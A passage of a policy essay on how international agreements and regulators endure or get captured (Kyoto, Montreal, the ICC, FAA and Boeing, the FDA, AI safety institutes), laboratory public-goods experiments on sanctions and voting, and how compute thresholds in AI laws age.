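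Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced Canada's withdrawal, saying that compliance would require buying about C$14 billion of permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the end of the period in which Canada would have missed its target. No other party banned trade with Canada or imposed any other serious penalty.

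All the countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets for 2008–2012 met them, though some had to buy permits, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry had made the targets easy for Russia and its neighbours. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, 2013–2020. The amendment that created this period needed 144 ratifications and took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Kyoto had no equivalent of Montreal's adjustments, so even willing countries could not bind themselves in time.

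Governments replaced Kyoto's approach with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own target, reviews it every five years and faces no penalty for missing it. Donald Trump took the United States out on 4 November 2020, but no other country followed, and Joe Biden brought it back on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

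The Paris Agreement has survived both US exits partly because it requires so little that other countries gain hardly anything by leaving. It has also been easy so far for a US president to rejoin. But Trump's memorandum of January 2026 also orders withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, and only parties to that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would require another Senate vote.

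Climate finance also remains less settled than the Montreal Protocol's fund. At the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments agreed on a roadmap for adaptation funding but left the baseline for tripling it open until 2027, according to Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*.

### Was Montreal just an easier problem?

The Montreal Protocol may have lasted mainly because CFCs were easy to replace. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* lists this among the usual explanations, together with the small number of sources, financial help and the treaty's flexibility. About twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from almost every power station, vehicle and farm. American officials also calculated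 that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. Few governments believed that cutting carbon dioxide alone would be worthwhile for them when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997.

The treaty's exceptions support this explanation. The parties usually allowed a use to continue until a substitute existed. Airlines, for example, still use halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas, to put out fires on aircraft because nothing else works as well, and the parties have kept allowing this use.

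But most substitutes were not on sale in 1987. Companies had done little to develop them while CFCs were cheap and legal, so the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty, whose binding schedule created a market for them. They were not always cheaper than CFCs, as the foam makers of Shandong and Hebei showed, and monitoring was needed where prices did not discourage CFC use. Low costs explain why governments could agree to a phase-out, but they explain less well how the parties brought the dates forward so quickly or reversed the increase in CFC-11.

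With only two treaties to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Kyoto lacked cheap substitutes, trade bans and quick adjustments all at once. A trade ban might not have saved Kyoto, since restricting trade with a non-member as large as the United States would have been very expensive for the members.

### How far AI resembles either case

Advanced AI chips, like CFCs, come from a small number of producers. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their smallest features. Treaty members could monitor these companies as China monitored its makers of carbon tetrachloride, and could refuse to sell chips to non-members. That threat would weaken as non-members learned to make their own.

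Breaking an AI agreement could bring larger gains than breaking the Montreal Protocol did. A foam maker that used CFC-11 saved some money on each batch, whereas a developer that ignored a limit on training might gain a lead over every rival. In the trade example, suppose that complying costs a country 30 instead of 10. Even if all 99 others have joined, the country loses only 24.75 in trade by staying out, so it stays out. To change that, the trade ban would have to cover something more valuable, such as the chips themselves.

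AI is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs in two respects. First, frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, have no obvious substitute. Smaller or more specialised models may be good enough for many businesses, and a limit on large models would encourage companies to improve them, but neither kind would satisfy a government that wants the strongest system for military use. Second, chipmakers would lose sales under a cap on computing power, whereas DuPont could expect to profit from a ban on CFCs.

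AI training also leaves nothing in the air for a distant station to measure, so an AI treaty could not rely on outside scientists to detect violations that inspectors missed.

The adjustment procedure is the easiest part to copy. A technical panel could report each year on how much computing power a dangerous model requires, and members could then lower the compute threshold by a vote that binds them all. EU law similarly lets the European Commission update AI thresholds by delegated act. Eight months from vote to effect may be too slow for AI, but the parties to a new treaty could choose a shorter delay. Getting governments to consent to binding votes is harder, because they will accept being outvoted on refrigerants more readily than on a technology they think could decide a war. A government that loses such a vote can still leave the treaty.

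## Historical cases: regulators that were captured or drifted from their task

Even if a treaty's members update its limits every year, officials still have to apply them. Regulatory capture can undermine their work, as can mission drift, in which a body gradually replaces its original purpose with another. A captured or drifting regulator can survive for decades, so survival statistics miss both problems. Most of the evidence on them comes from the United States.

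### Theories of capture

Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, argued that regulators go through a life cycle. Public anger leads to a new commission, which starts out zealous. The public then loses interest until only the industry still pays attention, and the ageing commission ends up protecting it. Weingast (1978) proposed a cycle that depends on voters instead of the agency's age. Producers dominate an agency when voters stop rewarding politicians for acting on its issue, and the agency can recover if voters take the issue up again. His evidence from congressional budgets, which he called tentative, counted against Bernstein's life cycle.

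The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation much as they would buy any other product. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list what governments can offer an industry: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. Politicians get votes, campaign money and jobs in return. Suppose a rule gains ten companies $1 million each and costs ten million customers $2 each. The customers lose twice as much in total as the companies gain, but each company has far more reason to fight for the rule than any customer has to fight against it.

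Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks therefore competed more with trains. He attributed this to railway influence. But thinly populated states have longer railway journeys and also less reason to fear heavy trucks. His theory also did not easily explain why Congress deregulated airlines and trucking from the late 1970s. In *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, the legal scholar Paul Mahoney attributes the deregulation to changes in how Congress was organised.

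Capture may also happen without any exchange of favours. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter discuss Nolan McCarty's argument that officials who regulate a complex industry depend on its companies for information, so even honest decisions may favour the industry. James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where officials adopt the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that following it serves the public.

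### A test for capture

A rule that suits an industry may still be a good rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore require three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift

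For the account of the public interest, Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket using the statutes that Congress has passed.

Many well-known allegations fail this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the influence of existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

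Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Suppose a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If capture wastes 25, the public still gains 15, so the capture is weak. If it wastes 50, the public would be better off without the regulation, and the capture is strong. Only strong capture justifies abolishing or completely replacing a regulator. In "corrosive" capture, companies weaken rules to save money instead of using them to keep out competitors.

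Intent matters for assigning blame, but less for durability, because a rule that officials have stopped applying has no effect either way.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained about railway rates. Court rulings weakened it at first, but by 1910 it could set maximum rates and suspend new ones. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, attributed its later decline to its choice of supporters. By the First World War the commission had ended the worst abuses, so merchants lost interest, while farmers were losing political power. It then turned to the railways for support.

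The railways defended the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) effectively. In 1950 the president proposed giving the chairmen of several commissions more power. After hearings dominated by railway witnesses and their allies, the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Five days later, the Senate let almost identical plans for two other commissions stand.

The commission's treatment of trucks shows how far its purpose had changed. In 1932 it reported "substantially no demand" for regulating truck rates to protect customers. It was mainly the railways that wanted regulation, in the form of minimum rates for their competitors. The commission endorsed regulation anyway, against the wishes of the main farm organisations and, at first, most truckers. In 1935 Congress gave it control over who could enter the trucking business and what they could charge.

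Bernard Diederich, a former government transport lawyer, recounts a famous example in The Federal Lawyer (2015). A trucking company in Omaha, tired of railway objections, filed a bogus rate for hauling Tibetan yak fat to Chicago. The railways protested that they already carried millions of tons of yak fat, and the commission ruled in their favour.

The shift in policy and the railways' part in it are well documented. It is harder to say that the commission betrayed the public interest, because Congress had told it in 1920 to set rates that would earn the railways a fair return. If statutes define the public interest, the commission was partly carrying out its legal mandate, and any capture happened in Congress.

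Historians dispute the rest of the story too. Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways had wanted federal regulation from the start. Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* replies that businessmen often proposed regulation as a concession, for fear of something worse. Albro Martin claimed that the commission had been too hard on the railways and starved them of capital before 1917. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, objects that competition from trucks, cars and airlines did more to cause the railways' decline.

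The commission's last years don't fit Bernstein's life cycle. By 1979, at 92 years old, it was approving 98% of applications to enter trucking, a year before Congress loosened the law. Congress abolished it in 1995 and moved its remaining work elsewhere. Restraining the railways was its main purpose for only about the first third of its 108 years.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

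The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that American aircraft are safe. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking, because it cannot hire enough engineers to do it all. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who did this work on its aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of Boeing's 87 certification plans to them. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the transport department's inspector general.

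The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn this in time. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

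A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had failed in its oversight and that Boeing had too much influence over it. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. But an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary found in January 2020 that delegating this work was sound and that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Defenders of delegation could also point out that US passenger airlines had almost no fatal accidents in the previous decade.

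The case meets part of the test for capture. Boeing lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law signed 24 days before the first crash. As with the railways, legislators had approved the shift. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Deception doesn't prove capture, but it is easier when the regulator relies on the company's account of its own product.

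The reforms have been partly reversed. In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and in December 2020 Congress required it to approve the employees Boeing chose for safety work. But in September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final inspections.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept its main purpose for much longer. Since 1938, companies have had to show the agency that a new drug is safe before selling it. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, resisted repeated pressure to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Congress then also required proof that drugs work, and companies still have to provide it.

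Moss and Carpenter report Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three health agencies, including the FDA, with the federal firearms bureau, which has been much less independent of gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise, had allies outside the industry, and were followed closely by the press and the public. These are plausible explanations for their greater independence, but four agencies are too few to show which factor mattered most, and a reputation for independence may result from independence as well as cause it.

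Some critics think the FDA has grown too close to the companies it regulates. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the FDA has agreed to deadlines for them. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Others have long complained that the FDA is too strict. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement to prove effectiveness had more than halved the number of new drugs. Political control is a separate danger. In March 2025 the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs.

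### AI institutes that changed their names

The United States and Britain each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites this as evidence that research bodies inside governments are politically fragile.

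The change does not look like capture by AI companies. In October 2024, a coalition that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. Congress did not, so the new administration could change the institute's mission without a vote.

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its staff and most of its technical research, so its mission changed less than the American institute's.

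Dependence on companies may be a slower threat to both bodies. Neither began with legal power to demand access to unreleased models, so they tested what companies agreed to share. A company that dislikes a report can delay sharing its next model or limit what testers see. Both bodies also recruited senior researchers from the industry. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became the American institute's head of AI safety, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British one. Few people outside the companies had the necessary skills, so the tests might have been weaker without these hires.

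### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, is based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about weak or absent regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the capture of academics, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through the companies' high status. These counts reflect what the experts noticed and feared, and don't measure how often any channel changed a policy.

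*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Wallsten describes Steven Callander's model of a race between policymakers who are learning how to regulate an industry and an industry that is gaining political power. If Callander is right, waiting for better evidence gives the industry time to gain more power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, however, that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also try to capture an AI regulator, to protect their jobs and businesses from AI.

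AI companies also disagree about regulation. In August 2025, investors and an OpenAI co-founder backed a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

Some large developers have also supported laws that would bind them. If such a law required outside audits, a cynical reading is that they support it because it would burden smaller rivals more. An audit costing $2 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but takes a tenth of the revenue of one with $20 million. The audits may also be lenient if companies choose and pay their own auditors, and a weak national law could replace stricter state laws. The favourable reading is that a developer already paying for careful tests wants its rivals to pay too. A law that binds all of them would then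 reduce the competitive pressure to cut back on testing, which is a good reason to pass it.

The details of a law are better evidence of capture than a company's support for it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to keeping out small competitors. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause in September 2025, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. This is consistent with corrosive capture, but the timing alone does not show who asked for the change or why. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would need to show that companies sought the removal, that it happened largely because of them, and that the audits would have served the public.

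### The record of safeguards

The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could switch regulators by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to it in 2007, and Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Wallsten proposes an irrevocable endowment for an AI research institute, so that its funders could not influence its work. That could protect research, but a regulator with legal powers also has to answer to elected politicians. A compulsory levy that companies cannot avoid by switching regulators, with the rate fixed for several years, would be a reasonable compromise.

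The evidence for limiting moves between regulators and industry is mixed. The ICC's commissioners and staff could not have economic ties to the companies they regulated, yet the commission still favoured the railways. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have inspected seems sensible. A ban on hiring from AI companies would probably deprive a regulator of too much expertise.

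Moss and Carpenter give arguments for and against having rival regulators. If several regulators each hold part of the information, a company has to win over all of them. But splitting a small pool of experts can leave every regulator more dependent on the industry. The savings banks illustrate another danger, that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Two AI institutes would therefore be a better safeguard if both had a legal right to inspect the same model, so that a developer could not choose the more lenient one.

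Outside audits have found serious problems at regulators, but an audit alone does not ensure that they are fixed. In October 2015, three years before the first 737 MAX crash, the transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked an effective way to staff and target its oversight of companies with delegated powers. Courts can strike down a captured regulator's decision, but only after someone with the right to sue does so. Publicity sometimes works faster. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, found that US mine inspectors became more aggressive after widely reported disasters. An auditor's warning about an AI regulator would carry more weight if the regulator had to reply in public by a fixed date.

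Scheduled reviews can make capture harder to sustain, because companies have to defend their gains repeatedly, but the reviews also give companies regular opportunities to win new ones. Congress expanded delegation to Boeing when it renewed the FAA's legal authority, and the FDA renegotiates its fees and deadlines with drug companies every five years. Companies would find it harder to steer a review of an AI regulator if the review had to begin with an independent report on how often the regulator had delayed a model, demanded changes or overruled a developer's own safety assessment.

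## Laboratory experiments on sanctions, voting and future generations

Historical cases rarely show which feature of an institution caused its outcome, because nobody can rerun, for example, the Montreal Protocol without its trade bans. In a laboratory, economists can give several groups the same problem, change one rule and compare the results. They often use a public goods game, in which money paid into a common pool earns more for the group, but each player does better by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others pay in.

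### A costly rule that attracted members

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment in which people left a group without a costly rule to join one that had it, the opposite of competitive erosion. Gürerk ran the experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, and they first published it in 2006.

The 84 participants played for 30 rounds in populations of 12. At the start of each round, everyone chose one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to that group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, regardless of what each had contributed. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one group could only keep, while members of the other could also spend them on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took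 three tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one.

If all 12 players join the sanctioning group and 11 of them contribute everything, the twelfth gains about 17 tokens by contributing nothing. Six tokens of punishment would take away 18, enough to cancel the gain, and would cost the other 11 players about half a token each.

In the first round, only 36.9% of participants chose the sanctioning group. Its members contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the group without sanctions, but punishment was so heavy that they earned less (38.1 tokens against 44.4). From the fifth round, however, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the other group, and participants moved to the sanctioning group. By the last round, 92.9% of participants chose it and contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while the few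 in the other group contributed nothing.

About 13% of all participants started this by joining the sanctioning group in the first round, paying in at least 15 tokens and punishing others. Most newcomers then copied them. About 63% began punishing as soon as they arrived, although a selfish player would have left punishment to others. Punishing cost less as free-riders became rarer, and towards the end it reduced a high contributor's earnings by less than 2%.

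Rewards did not work as a substitute for punishment. In a follow-up experiment, Gürerk found that cooperation started fairly high in a group that could only reward, then declined to a low level. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. In another follow-up, participants who had seen the results of an earlier session were less reluctant to join the punishing group and wasted less on punishment. A new AI inspectorate might similarly have an easier start if an older one had published its results.

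The main finding has held up fairly well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reported an exact replication with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants were in the sanctioning group at the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw the group's members did not earn significantly more than outsiders. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not recur, since between 53% and 69% of participants chose them in the first round. Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that the cost of punishing was rather arbitrary, and that nobody yet knows how high it could go before the sanctioning group lost its advantage.

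The sanctioning group could win because outsiders got nothing from its pool. If all 12 players had instead shared both pools equally, with six players in each group and only the sanctioning group contributing, everyone would have received 16 tokens from the pools. Outsiders would also have kept their own 20, so nobody would have had a financial reason to join the sanctioning group. The experiment is therefore encouraging mainly for AI rules that reserve benefits for members. It gives no reason to expect restraint to spread when outsiders can enjoy its results, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, without restraining themselves.

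### Agreeing to create an enforcer

Gürerk's participants could join an existing sanctioning group, whereas players in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) had to decide whether to create an institution. The same four people played together for 20 rounds. Each received 20 points a round, and every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points, or 0.65 in a second version.

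Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join a body whose members had to contribute everything. The willing players then voted, and the body formed only if all of them agreed. Its members shared a cost of 2 points. Players who stayed out could contribute as little as they liked.

In the first version, each member of a three-member body earned about 23.3 points and the outsider earned 44, compared with 20 each if nobody cooperated. All four players gained, but the outsider gained about seven times as much as each member. Barrett's models imply that players interested only in their own points would accept this, because the body would collapse if any of the three left.

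When exactly three of the four players were willing to join, they usually refused to form the body, which formed in only 23% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second. When all four were willing, it formed in 69% and 91% of cases. Overall, 43% of attempts succeeded in the first version and 61% in the second, and most of the resulting bodies included all four players.

In the first version, the option of creating a body more than doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the second, contributions averaged 14.1 points with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Failed attempts to create a body may have lowered contributions in the second version. When no body formed, players contributed 8.5 points on average, less than the 12.4 from players who never had the option, although this difference is only marginally significant.

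Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness, but players may also have been bargaining. A body with all four members gave each of them 31.5 points. Refusing a body of three meant giving up 3.3 points in one round for the chance of getting 8.2 more than that body offered in every later round if the fourth player joined. In AI agreements, a government that refuses on principle to let a rival free-ride will stay out of a partial treaty for good, whereas one that is bargaining may accept the treaty once it loses hope that the rival will join.

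Larger groups are much worse at forming such bodies. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) compared groups of four, eight and twelve, adjusting the payoffs so that a body covering the same share of the group was equally profitable at every size. In groups of eight or twelve, bodies almost never formed. Rarely was everyone willing to join, and when nearly everyone was, somebody usually voted against a body that did not bind the rest.

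The share of people who objected to such a body did not rise with group size, but a larger group is more likely to contain at least one objector. If each willing player has a 10% chance of voting no, a body that leaves out one person has a 73% chance of forming in a group of four, 48% in a group of eight and 31% in a group of twelve.

An AI treaty is therefore more likely to form if only three or four states have to agree. If more are needed, the treaty should not give each of them a veto over whether it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol's ratification threshold avoided such vetoes, but a state that dislikes free-riders could still decline to ratify.

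### Leaving something for the next group

People who benefit from a durable rule may not yet be born when others have to make sacrifices for it, so they can neither reward nor punish those who decide. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this problem experimentally in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Groups of five players, called generations, took turns drawing from a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another one.

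A selfish player would take 20 units, because leaving some for later groups earns the player nothing. The researchers compared three ways of deciding, with 20 pools for each. In the first, each player chose freely. In the second, all five players took the median of their five proposals. In the third, three players took the median of their own three proposals, while the other two chose freely.

| How players decided | First groups that left a full pool | All groups that left a full pool |
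|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 20% | 6% |
| Vote binding three of the five | 70% | 32% |
| Vote binding all five | 100% | 100% |

The last column also includes groups that inherited an empty pool. Under free choice, no pool was still full when the fourth generation arrived, although 68% of players had taken no more than their fair share of 10 units.

Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose cooperators take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Under free choice, the pool survives only if all five people cooperate, which has about a 15% chance of happening if 68% of people are cooperators. With a binding vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance rises to 81%. Voting also changed what people chose, because they no longer had to fear holding back while others emptied the pool. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, which makes the chance of a cooperative majority almost 99%.

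Partial voting failed because the two players not bound by the vote could undo the restraint of the other three. If the three bound players took 10 units each, the pool survived only if the other two took no more than 20 between them. If the other two took 20 each, the bound players could save the pool only by taking no more than about 3 units each.

How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of harm. If one unrestrained developer could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that left out two of the five leading developers might achieve very little. If harm rises steadily with the number of careless developers, as it might with AI-assisted fraud, an agreement among only some developers would still prevent some of it. The experiment more closely resembles the first case because the pool had a sharp threshold.

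Binding votes also worked under harder conditions. When the researchers made a next generation less likely or cut the amount that groups could safely take to 40 or 30 units, at least 71% of groups still left a full pool. But a binding vote only enforces what the majority wants, so if most players had been selfish, voting would have emptied the pool and forced the cooperators to take part. Hauser and colleagues also found that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but they call this evidence preliminary and stress that it is only a correlation.

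Even the fully binding vote would be unreliable over a very long period. The researchers simulated thousands of longer games by drawing at random from the players' actual decisions. After 15 generations, 84% of pools were still full when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound three of the five players. These results imply that a pool's chance of failing in each generation was roughly 1.2% and 24%, respectively. If the lower rate stayed constant, a pool would have about a 31% chance of lasting 100 generations.

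### Small stakes and equal players

The sums were small. Hauser's participants, American workers on the online labour market Mechanical Turk, earned 50 cents plus a bonus of at most a dollar, and Kosfeld's earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours. People who give up 50 cents for strangers might not give up a lead in AI. The experiments were also very short. Nobody had to keep a rule after its founders had retired, and a "generation" was five people making one decision each.

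The other experiments recruited from volunteer pools at European university laboratories, which tend to be mostly students. Hauser's sample was more varied, but about half of the recruits failed the comprehension quizzes and were excluded from the analysis. All the players were also individuals acting on their own behalf. A minister or chief executive answers to voters or shareholders, who may not let them pay to punish a free-rider when others get most of the benefit. AI agents acting for governments or companies might not share the willingness to punish that got Gürerk's sanctioning group started.

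Enforcement was also unusually safe. In Kosfeld's main experiment, the computer imposed full contributions on members, so nobody could cheat. In Gürerk's, players had to punish each other themselves, but the computer shuffled the list of names every round, so a punished player could not tell whom to retaliate against later. Governments generally know who has sanctioned them. Every player in Gürerk's experiment also had the same 20 tokens to punish with, so no free-rider could become too strong for the others to punish.

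Players also could not grow by investing their earnings, which matters most for competitive erosion. In the 2006 experiment, according to Lo Iacono and colleagues, the group without sanctions earned about 16% more per round before the fifth round, and the sanctioning group earned about 14% more afterwards. If each player's resources had grown in proportion to these earnings, a player outside the sanctioning group would have had about 80% more than one inside it after four rounds, and the insider would have needed about five more rounds to catch up. The sanctioning group would still have won, but only if its richer rivals had not interfered with it during those nine rounds.

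## The record so far: AI rules from 2023 to 2026

The technology that AI rules cover changes every year, unlike the game in these experiments, which stayed the same in every round. Most of the rules for advanced AI cover only the most capable models, so lawmakers needed a way to identify those models early. They chose training compute as the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

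### The main triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society as a whole. In the United States, President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same figure and was the first American statute to define the models it covers by compute, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

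| Rule | Trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and, for most duties, more than $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
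| US export rule on remote access | Computing capacity equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips | Issued in November 2026 |

Neither compute figure marks a known boundary between safe and dangerous models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that nothing in the research literature suggests that models above 10²⁶ FLOP are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of that figure wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the European threshold but well below the American one.

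### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10²⁵ FLOP |
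|---|---|
| 1.7 times (doubling every 16 months) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

At the highest rate, a single graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second could complete the training run in a little over five days, and no inspector could find a run that small. Even at the slowest rate, an equally capable model would fall well under the threshold within three years.

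The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to a standard approximation that multiplies six by the model's 37 billion active parameters and its 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of training text). That is less than a sixth of the estimate for the original GPT-4, yet V3 did better on most published tests, which implies that training became nearly three times as efficient each year. V3 is also below the European threshold.

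Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. The first model it identified above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It then projected how many notable models would pass that figure under three scenarios for investment and competition:

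| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These counts leave out obscure models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator could face many more. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore reach any given level roughly a year and a half before the number above 10²⁶ does, and would pass 200 around the middle of 2028.

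The two kinds of ageing require opposite corrections. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while Epoch AI suggests raising it over time to keep the number of covered models manageable. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that a threshold could cover some models it should leave out and miss others it should cover.

The right correction depends on what the rule is for. According to the European Commission, the AI Act is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, which is a reason to raise the threshold over time. California's law concerns models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO's *California SB 53* (2025). A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models appear, which is a reason to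 lower the threshold over time, at least until society has better defences.

### Compute that the thresholds miss

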